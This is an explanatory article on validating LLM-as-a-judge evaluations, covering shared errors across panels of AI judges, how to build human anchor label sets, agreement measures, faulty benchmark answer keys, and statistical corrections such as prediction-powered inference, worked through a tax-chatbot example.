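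The 32 judges were worth about two votes when the only measure was whether each judge matched the correct label. That measure treats all wrong labels the same. But if 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent another and 10 percent the third, a judge that picks the second label is closer to human opinion than one that picks the third. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of the human labels, and worked out how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close.

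| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting right and wrong | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| People who would match the human spread equally well | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Projected ceiling on that number with unlimited judges | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| People whose errors would be equally varied | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last row makes the panel look best, but it measures only how many different ways the judges go wrong. Variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Li and colleagues constructed a small panel that matched human opinion less well when its errors were more varied. The ceilings are based on the assumption that additional judges would resemble the existing ones. A partly different panel of 32 judges rated a separate set of 1,000 online comments for toxicity and came as close to the human spread as about 1.5 people.

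Choosing judges well helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all four datasets. The panel of the most accurate individual models was never the best available. Replacing at most two of its members raised the variety measure by between 24.8 and 56.0 percent and accuracy by between 0.10 and 1.10 percentage points. The models removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. The strongest models made largely the same mistakes, so a weaker model with different mistakes contributed more.

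The accuracy gains are small and may shrink on new items, because Li and colleagues measured them on the same items they used to choose the panels. The method also depends on human labels throughout. Without them, a team could see how often two judges disagree, but not whether a judge that often disagrees with the others is correcting them or is just worse.

### What judges can find by checking one another

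Panels reduce random error, and their disagreements help locate mistakes. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9 percent of those verdicts were right. When the judges split, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time. Someone who reviewed all 681 split items would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. On the other 29, all nine judges gave the same wrong label. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong.

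Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that judges can be assessed without any human labels. They point out that human annotators are unreliable too, agreeing only 63 and 66 percent of the time in two well-known datasets. Their alternative, SAGE, tests whether a judge's preferences are coherent. It shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders to see whether the preference flips. It also checks whether the preferences form a consistent ranking, so a judge that puts A above B and B above C should not put C above A.

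These tests find real faults. On 650 questions with six answers each, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15 percent. Across thirteen models, the SAGE results correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two benchmarks that have established right answers. This is good evidence that inconsistent judges tend to be inaccurate, but it comes from comparison with labelled benchmarks, so the method still depends indirectly on labels.

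SAGE's tests can rule out a judge, but a good result doesn't show that the judge is accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would do well, because it would never change its mind when the order of the answers changed, and its preferences would form a perfect ranking.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar gap with a simpler kind of consistency. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3 percent of the answers and Qwen on 92.3 percent, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average ratings of nine people. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, scored answers an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale, and no one could have detected this error from the repeated scores alone. The study is small and the judges are weak by current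 standards, so the exact figures are poor evidence of how well today's best models judge.

Adding more AI judges or running the same judge again can catch one judge's slips, its sensitivity to the order of answers and some of its bias towards its own work, because the verdicts will differ. Neither can catch a mistake that all the judges make. Suppose a tax allowance changed last month, after every model on a company's panel of judges was trained, and nobody has given the judges the new rule. The company's chatbot applies the old allowance, every judge passes the answer, and each gives the same verdict when asked again. To find the mistake, someone has to compare an answer that the whole panel approved with the current law.

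## Building a set of human labels to check a judge against

The tax company can find the mistakes that all its judges share only if people mark some of the answers without the judges' help. These marked answers are its anchor set. The company has to build this set carefully, because several choices along the way can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

### Deciding what the labels mean

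An adviser may not notice that "correct" is ambiguous until they read an answer that names the right deduction but leaves out the deadline for claiming it. They then have to decide whether the omission makes the answer incorrect, and may want to change the marks on earlier answers.

People's criteria can change as they grade a model's outputs, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded outputs from a model that picked out well-known names in tweets. As they graded, they redefined their criteria and added new ones, and several wanted to change earlier grades. One who had graded before choosing any criteria found rules that the model's instructions did not mention.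 Another, who had chosen criteria first, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples beforehand.

Nine volunteers from Twitter are a small group, but the problem is easy to recognise and takes little work to guard against. The company's advisers can mark a trial batch of a few dozen answers, argue about the hard ones, rewrite the marking guide and then freeze it. The trial marks should stay out of the anchor set unless the advisers redo them under the final guide. The advisers won't find every gap this way, since some criteria occur to people only when they see a particular output. If the guide changes later, someone has to relabel the affected items.

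Experts may need help writing the guide. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*). The team's teaching experts struggled to design criteria when they knew little about AI, and repetitive tasks tired them. Developers and experts therefore worked out the criteria together.

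Narrow questions also help. Three EvalGen participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. An adviser marking a long letter about an estate could use the kind of fact checklist suggested earlier for judges, which is easier than scoring the whole letter out of ten.

### Choosing the items and the labellers

The items should come from the work the judge will do. For the tax company, that means a random sample of last month's 10,000 answers, with the long letters included.

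A random draw may contain few bad answers, though. If 80 percent of the chatbot's answers are correct, a sample of 200 has only about 40 wrong ones. A judge that caught 20 of those 40 could have a true specificity anywhere between about 35 and 65 percent. The company can add more answers that it suspects are wrong, as long as it records how it chose them and reweights the results, as the LongDS-Bench figures needed. (Which items to label on a tight budget is a larger question.)

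Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built an anchor set of this kind from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models answered 26,598 questions, and the researchers picked 3,800 for ten physicians to label. In 80 percent of those, no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, so the researchers expected more wrong answers among them. The sample is good for testing judges on difficult cases, but a judge's raw agreement rate on the 3,800 is not an estimate of its agreement rate on the full pool.

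Whether to use experts or crowd workers depends on the property being judged. Ordinary readers can judge whether an explanation is clear to them, but judging a diagnosis takes physicians. Even physicians sometimes lack the expertise to judge an answer, so Philipp and colleagues let them abstain. The physicians did so more often on questions they found hard. Without that option, the anchor set would have recorded their guesses as confident labels. Seven of the nine AI judges in the study, by contrast, abstained on no more than 0.51 percent of answers.

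### Labelling before seeing the judge's verdict

An adviser could be shown the judge's verdict and asked only for corrections, which seems efficient. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a model's suggestions affects the labels people give. In the study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme. The New York conversations were about health and vaccine decisions, with themes such as mistrust and family influence. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by the open model Llama.

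On the New York excerpts, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent when people worked unaided, and by between 81 and 87 percent when they could see GPT-4's labels, depending on how the screen presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but they scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen them.

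Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. They also felt more confident. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Agreement among labellers who have all seen the same suggestions is therefore poor evidence that the labels are good.

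The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so a tax adviser checking a deduction might be less easily swayed. But the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. The article adds that many teams feed such corrections back to the judge as examples, which passes the bias on.

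Seeing a model's labels can also help people notice what they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from their words, a model correctly identified some examples that the annotators had overlooked. The annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own first judgments, so those judgments were independent of it.

The tax company can do the same and keep both sets of marks, but it should score the judge against the first set, because the revised marks favour the judge. An adviser who reconsiders only the disputed answers will correct the slips that the judge exposed but will not recheck the mistakes they both made.

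### Measuring agreement

Suppose the judge and an adviser have each marked the same 100 answers:

| | Adviser: right | Adviser: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 90 | 4 |
| Judge failed | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds impressive. But each of them passed 94 percent of the answers, so they would often have agreed by luck. If they had passed answers at random at that rate, both would have passed 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4 percent, and both would have failed 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore about 88.7 percent after rounding. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the two actually closed:

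**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the adviser 94 times, two more than this judge did, but its kappa would have been 0.

If the judge and the adviser had each passed only half the answers, the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Kappas from different sets are therefore hard to compare, because two careful labellers will get a lower kappa in a month with few wrong answers. The full table is more useful than either the agreement rate or the kappa.

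At least part of the anchor set needs two or more independent labels per item, because otherwise a team can't tell how much of the disagreement with the judge comes from the humans. In the German medical study, all ten physicians labelled a core of 200 questions. Two physicians labelled each of the other 3,600, and a tenth physician helped when the first two had not settled every answer. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, so a team should not assume that experts who label one property consistently can do the same for another.

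Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine AI judges, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus. The comparable figure for the physicians was 0.709, with each physician compared against a consensus that left out their own labels. The judge therefore disagrees with the panel about as often as a physician does. This doesn't show that it is nearly as good as a physician, because its reasons for disagreeing may be better or worse. The physicians could also see the flashcard's answer as they worked, so some of their agreement with each other may come from the card.

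Disagreement between people limits what we can learn by comparing a judge with them. Suppose an adviser's pass-or-fail labels are right 90 percent of the time. A flawless judge would agree with the adviser on only 90 percent of items. Another judge with the same agreement rate could be right on as few as 80 percent, by the bounds worked out earlier for chains of judges. To tell these judges apart, someone has to look up the law on the disputed answers.

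### Items with more than one defensible label

A human and a judge can label an answer differently without either being wrong. Suppose a client asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, and the chatbot replies with a correct one-line "yes". An adviser could defend labelling that answer either helpful or unhelpful. If the form allows only one label, the adviser picks one, perhaps out of habit. A judge that would also accept either label may tend to pick the other one, and the two will then appear to disagree even though their assessments are the same.

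Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how forcing raters to pick a single option affects the choice of judge. They propose asking raters to tick every option they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by validating against single forced labels performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

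An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), contains a case in which the best judge changes. Five models rated online comments for toxicity. The human data did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the people in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". They then calculated how often each judge would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to allow or suppress a comment:

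| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Choosing the judge by ordinary agreement with the majority label gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, because the recorded human labels are the same throughout. The table is no guide to which model to use, since nobody measured the share in the first column and both models are old. But it shows that the best judge can depend on information that a form with forced labels doesn't collect.

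Adding an option such as "could go either way" lets raters record some of the ambiguity in an item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one label per item on a form that covered every case did as well as three labels per item on a form that forced a choice. With the form held fixed, going from one label per item to three helped more than anything else they varied. Because the raters were simulated, the exact saving in labels may not carry over to real people.

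When two of the tax company's advisers disagree because one overlooked a rule, the company should settle the disagreement, since the statute shows which label is correct. When both read the answer carefully and still disagree about whether it is helpful, the company should keep both labels. A majority vote would treat the two cases the same way, so the original labels are worth keeping even when the company also records a final one.

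### Keeping the set apart and up to date

Many teams adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees closely enough with the human labels, but those labels can then no longer show how well the judge will do on new items. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the instructions on 100 labelled answers, and every version has a true agreement rate of 85 percent. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 91 percent by luck alone. Teams can avoid this problem by splitting the anchor set, tuning the judge on one part and using the other only for the final check.

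The held-back part must also stay out of the training data of the judge and the chatbot, which is harder once a set is public. Philipp and colleagues released their questions, answers and physician labels, so other researchers can check the work, but future judges may have been trained on them.

An anchor set also goes out of date. The company needs new items when tax law changes, when the chatbot is updated and when the judge moves to a new model. It also needs them at regular intervals, because clients' questions change. If it keeps some old items and checks that their labels are still right, it can tell whether a change in the agreement rate comes from the judge or from the new items.

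### Errors in expert answer keys

Answer keys are also human labels, and some of their answers are plainly wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct option is a sudden fall in the number of animals available as food.

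Harder benchmarks written by experts have turned out to contain many errors. Epoch AI, a research group, revised its own FrontierMath problems and reported the results in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). FutureHouse, an AI company, examined part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose questions are meant to lie at the limit of expert knowledge. The Decoder reported the results in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, two of which appear below.

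| Benchmark | How the auditors found errors | Result | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% of problems | Corrected 135 problems, removed 12 |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | Human review and AI analysis of published research | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading | Released a smaller, vetted set |
| HLE, physics | Physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt | 86 of 98 failures due to a faulty question or key | Removed the 86 questions |
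| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | Physicists reviewed the questions and keys | 30 of 50 questions faulty | Repaired 29, removed 1 |

HLE's original reviewers were experts too, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Experts also vetted FrontierMath. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced the AI-assisted review in May 2026, the review had already flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was higher.

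Corrections can change scores a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, but mostly because there were fewer questions. Its average was equivalent to about 95 right answers out of 202 before the corrections and about 91 out of 116 after. The physicists also reviewed only questions the model had failed, so any wrong answer in the key that matched the model's stayed in. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence that faulty material had been hiding the model's ability, because 49 of its 50 questions remained and the score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

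The grading software had marked some correct answers wrong. On PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6*P*/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the software compared how they were written and gave no credit. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent, and it moved from last of three models to first by a narrow margin.

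A single audit will not find everything. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to pick out suspicious questions for an expert to review, and the expert found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision of two popular mathematics tests had missed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked HLE with a combination of expert review and cross-checks by models, and passed 668 items in the first stage, before turning to repairs.

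### Whether human labels are any firmer than AI labels

Experts can get many answers wrong, and AI models can help to find the errors, so human labels may well be less accurate than AI ones. They can still be the better check on an AI judge if their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's and someone has measured how common those mistakes are.

Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 pass-or-fail items. An adviser labels the same items and gets 10 percent wrong, independently of the judge's errors. The two will agree on about 82 items, so the judge will seem less accurate than it is. But if the company knows the adviser's error rate, it can calculate the judge's actual accuracy: (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.90.

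Now suppose a closely related AI model supplies the labels instead and gets only 5 items wrong, all of them among the judge's 10 mistakes. The judge will agree with these labels on 95 items. These labels contain half as many errors as the adviser's, but they make the judge look more accurate than it is, and the comparison doesn't reveal this.

To estimate the adviser's error rate, the company can have a second adviser label some items and then check a sample against the statute. The sample should include items on which the advisers agreed, because both may have learned the same outdated rule. The calculation is less reliable on hard questions, where people and models are both more likely to be wrong. A label is not independent if the adviser saw the judge's verdict first or asked a chatbot for help.

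An audit of medical exam questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how hard it is to check answer keys without independent people. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 keys, most of them for questions on which leading models disagreed or which all twelve models in the study had failed. It flagged 136, and a second AI reviewer told to defend the published keys still rejected 125 of those. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

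On 94 of the questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key, and 59 of these questions were still flagged after review. The keys may be wrong, or the auditor may share a mistake with the models it was meant to check. A physician could find out which by consulting the medical literature.

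## Correcting a judge's scores with a small number of human labels

The tax company's advisers have now labelled 400 randomly chosen answers without seeing any judge's verdicts. The company can use this anchor set both to test a judge and to correct the judge's score on all 10,000 answers. Suppose a judge stricter than the first passes 80 percent of the 10,000. On the anchor set, it passes 95 percent of the answers that the advisers marked correct and fails 70 percent of those they marked wrong.

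### The correction formula

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work backwards from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Call the true share of correct answers θ, the judge's pass rate *p*, its sensitivity *q*₁ and its specificity *q*₀. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so

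**p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)**

Solving for θ gives

**θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

For the tax company this is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.50/0.65, which is about 0.77. If 7,692 of 10,000 answers are correct, the judge passes about 7,308 of them and about 692 of the 2,308 wrong ones, for a total of 8,000, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

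The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. The company's judge has a J of 0.65, so its raw scores shrink any real difference in the share of correct answers to 65 percent of its size. If the company improved its chatbot from 77 to 95 percent correct, the judge's pass rate would rise only from 80 to about 92 percent. The raw score would be too high for the old chatbot and too low for the new one.

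A small J also magnifies errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. The agreeable judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 25 percent, has a J of only 0.21. It passed 91.8 percent of the answers, which the formula correctly converts to 80 percent. But if the company had measured the specificity as 20 percent, the formula would give 74 percent, and at 30 percent it would give 84. With about 80 wrong answers in its anchor set, the company would know the specificity only to within 9 or 10 points.

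### Why the interval must cover both samples

The corrected score depends on two samples, the 10,000 answers that the judge marked and the 400 that the advisers labelled. Someone who considered only the first would report 80 percent, give or take 0.8 points, and the true figure of 77 would lie well outside that range. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of error. With *n* judged answers, and *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong answers in the anchor set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

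**[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²**

If the 400 labels divide into 308 correct and 92 wrong, the 95 percent margin is about 4.6 points either way. Only the first term shrinks as the judge marks more answers, and it makes up just 7 percent of the variance, so running the judge on another million answers would barely narrow the margin.

If the company had ignored the judge and reported the share of the 400 answers that its advisers passed, the margin would have been about 4.1 points. In this case, the corrected estimate is therefore less precise than one made without the judge. The correction formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It leaves out the most direct evidence in the anchor set, that the advisers passed 77 percent of the answers.

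Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score does better than the labels alone. Even with unlimited judged answers, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above about 85 percent. At 90 percent, the true pass rate must also be between about 17 and 83 percent. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

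### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four other statisticians introduced it in 2023. It starts from the judge's average on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overscored the labelled items.

Suppose the judge's average is 0.80 on the large set, and that on the 400 labelled answers the advisers average 0.74 and the judge 0.79. The judge overscored by 0.05, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The same sum in a different order shows what the judge contributes:

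**0.74 + (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.75**

The advisers' own average is 0.74. The judge rated the labelled answers one point lower than the full set, which suggests that the random sample was slightly worse than the full set, so the estimate goes up by one point. The judge's scores are used only to adjust the advisers' average for this sampling error.

A poor judge is a poor guide to that luck, and its adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. With large enough samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. For the tax company's original figures, the methods compare as follows:

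| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score, sampling error only | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| Correction formula | 77% | ±4.6 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 77% | ±4.1 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 77% | ±3.1 points |

The result that looks most precise is the wrong one. Of the others, only the last benefits from the judge, which makes 400 human labels about as informative as 730 would be alone.

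Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the unweighted version is more precise than the correction formula whenever the judge is imperfect. They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes as labels. On a 100-point scale, the correction formula's 90 percent intervals for the win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide, while the weighted method's averaged 27 to 30.

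Those intervals were still no narrower than the human votes alone would have given. Each labelled set held only 41 to 49 votes, and a standard calculation gives an interval of about 25 points for that many. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores added little information.

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled items to be a random sample of the whole, but the correction formula has the advantage of working even when their mix of good and bad answers is different. Suppose the company had filled half of its anchor set with wrong answers to measure specificity better. The judge would pass 62.5 percent of that set and the advisers 50 percent. Prediction-powered inference would subtract this 12.5-point gap from 80 and give 67.5 percent instead of 77. Weighting the answers by how the company chose them would fix this. The correction formula would still give 77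 because it uses only the error rates, which do not depend on the mix.

Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, and they point out that a judge may treat long answers, or answers in a certain style, differently. If the company filled its anchor set with obvious mistakes, the judge would catch a larger share of them than of the mistakes in ordinary work, and the formula's estimate would be wrong too.

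### At most twice the labels

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found a limit to how much labelling a judge can save, even with the best possible method. This limit is low for the newest models.

Their argument begins with the noise in a sample of human labels. Some of the variation in the human verdicts is predictable from the judge's verdicts. That share is ρ², the square of the correlation between the two. Even an unlimited supply of judge verdicts can remove only the predictable share of the noise, so *n* human labels are worth at most

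***n* / (1 − ρ²)**

labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat this for pass-or-fail verdicts if it uses only the verdicts themselves and ignores what is in each item. A cleverer formula won't help.

The next step is to find the correlation, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is given by

**ρ² = θ/(1 − θ) × (q₁ − p)² / (p(1 − p))**

Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 40 percent. The judge looks good because it agrees with the human labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 85 percent, of items. It passes 87 percent of the answers, so the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is 9 × 0.03² / (0.87 × 0.13), or about 0.072. Combining 500 human labels with the AI verdicts therefore gives about the same precision as 500/0.928, or about 539, human labels alone, which saves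 the company about 39 labels.

This judge fails 13 of every 100 answers, but 9 of those 13 are correct, so its failing verdicts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. If the chatbot were right only half the time, and the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent, the 500 labels would be worth about 980. The agreement rate would still be 85 percent, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

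Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when a judge's agreement rate is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Such a judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If all its mistakes are on the wrong answers, the judge passes everything and doesn't help. The most useful judge with 100 mistakes fails all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 correct ones. Half of its failing verdicts are then mistaken, and someone still has to find out which half. This judge makes each human label as useful as 1.8 labels would be without it. For a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model, that figure approaches 2 only as the model's score approaches 100 percent.

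This condition is likely to hold when developers test a new model that is better than any available judge, on a task where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, its scores can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most ten instead of two, although a real judge may fall well short of that.

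In this situation, the judge's raw scores can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several new models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some others. If the judge marks them against its own answers, it counts every extra correct answer as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Llama 3 70B, which scored 79 percent on the test itself, got the order of the ten leading models badly wrong.

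The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The best possible gain stayed below two unless a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert judges of chatbot answers, the gain approached two for some of the six models but never reached it. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

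### Ways around the limit

The proof itself is not tied to old models. It applies whenever the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it evaluates, and Dorner and colleagues name several cases where this need not happen. Judging may be much easier than doing, or developers may have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. The model under test may also be a cheap one that a strong judge easily outperforms. (Choosing which items to label can help as well.)

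The LongDS-Bench judge had an easy task because it was given an answer key. It agreed with people on about 94 percent of answers, and the models it graded were right only about 40 percent of the time. From the published counts, ρ² comes to about 0.75, so combining the judge's scores with a random sample of human labels would have given about as precise an estimate as four times as many labels alone. But the benchmark's developers had to write and check the key that made the judge so accurate. In such cases, some of the expert work that the company saves on labels goes into the reference answers.

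Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned the same mathematics into practical advice by simulating many kinds of judge. When ρ² was 0.4, the judge made each human label worth about 1.5 labels, and at 0.6 about 2.3. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends not using the judge. The effective number of labels, when people have labelled *n* of *N* items, is approximately

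***n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))**

so a judge is most useful when the unlabelled set is much larger than the labelled one. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each system or condition in the comparison, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. The team must also have tuned the judge on other items, or the correction will be too small.

### Comparing two systems

Companies often care less about a single score than about whether a new version is better than the old one. If the same judge scores both versions, its bias cancels out only if it errs equally on both, and a change to the system can change how the judge errs.

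Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data. A student adds rules for plain writing to the instructions of an AI interview coach, and a judge scores 60 pieces of feedback from each version, each out of 25. The new version's feedback is truly 1.5 points better, but it is also shorter, and the judge favors longer feedback. The judge's scores show almost no difference, with the new version 0.08 points behind. The student then labels 15 items from each version and applies prediction-powered inference, which corrects the scores without the student having to suspect that length is the problem. The new version comes out 1.43 points ahead, with a 95 percent interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

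The judge in that example agreed closely with the student's labels, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High agreement did not prevent wrong conclusions in Arawjo's other simulations either. When two systems were equally good, statistical tests on raw judge scores should have reported a difference, a false alarm, 5 percent of the time. For ratings on a scale, the tests gave the most false alarms when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false alarms about 37 percent of the time. A likely reason is that random errors in a noisier judge's scores hide its bias, while a more consistent judge makes even a small bias look like a real difference.

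Labelling answers from both systems costs twice as much as labelling answers from one. Because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, a company might try to save this money by measuring them once, on one model's answers, and using them in the correction formula for every later model. This is called shared calibration, while model-specific calibration uses fresh labels for each model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly shared calibration can fail. When two models share the same error rates, the correction formula for the difference between them reduces to

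**difference in true scores = difference in judge's scores / J**

If the judge treats the two models differently, part of the difference between their scores is bias, and dividing by J magnifies that bias. With a J of 0.4, a bias of 10 points becomes 25. Prediction-powered inference does not avoid this problem, since Fiedler proves that it reduces to the same correction formula when models share calibration.

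Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models under test were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. The benchmark's answer key played the part of the human labels. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better. The estimates of its lead, in points, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
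|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction formula, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction formula, error rates from each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, labels from each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large passed 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's, so its raw scores ranked Gemma 3, the better model, below Qwen. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by the judge's J on Qwen's responses, 0.382, gives about −33. The 95 percent interval ran from −49 to −19, so anyone who used this calibration for both models would have been confident that Qwen was better.

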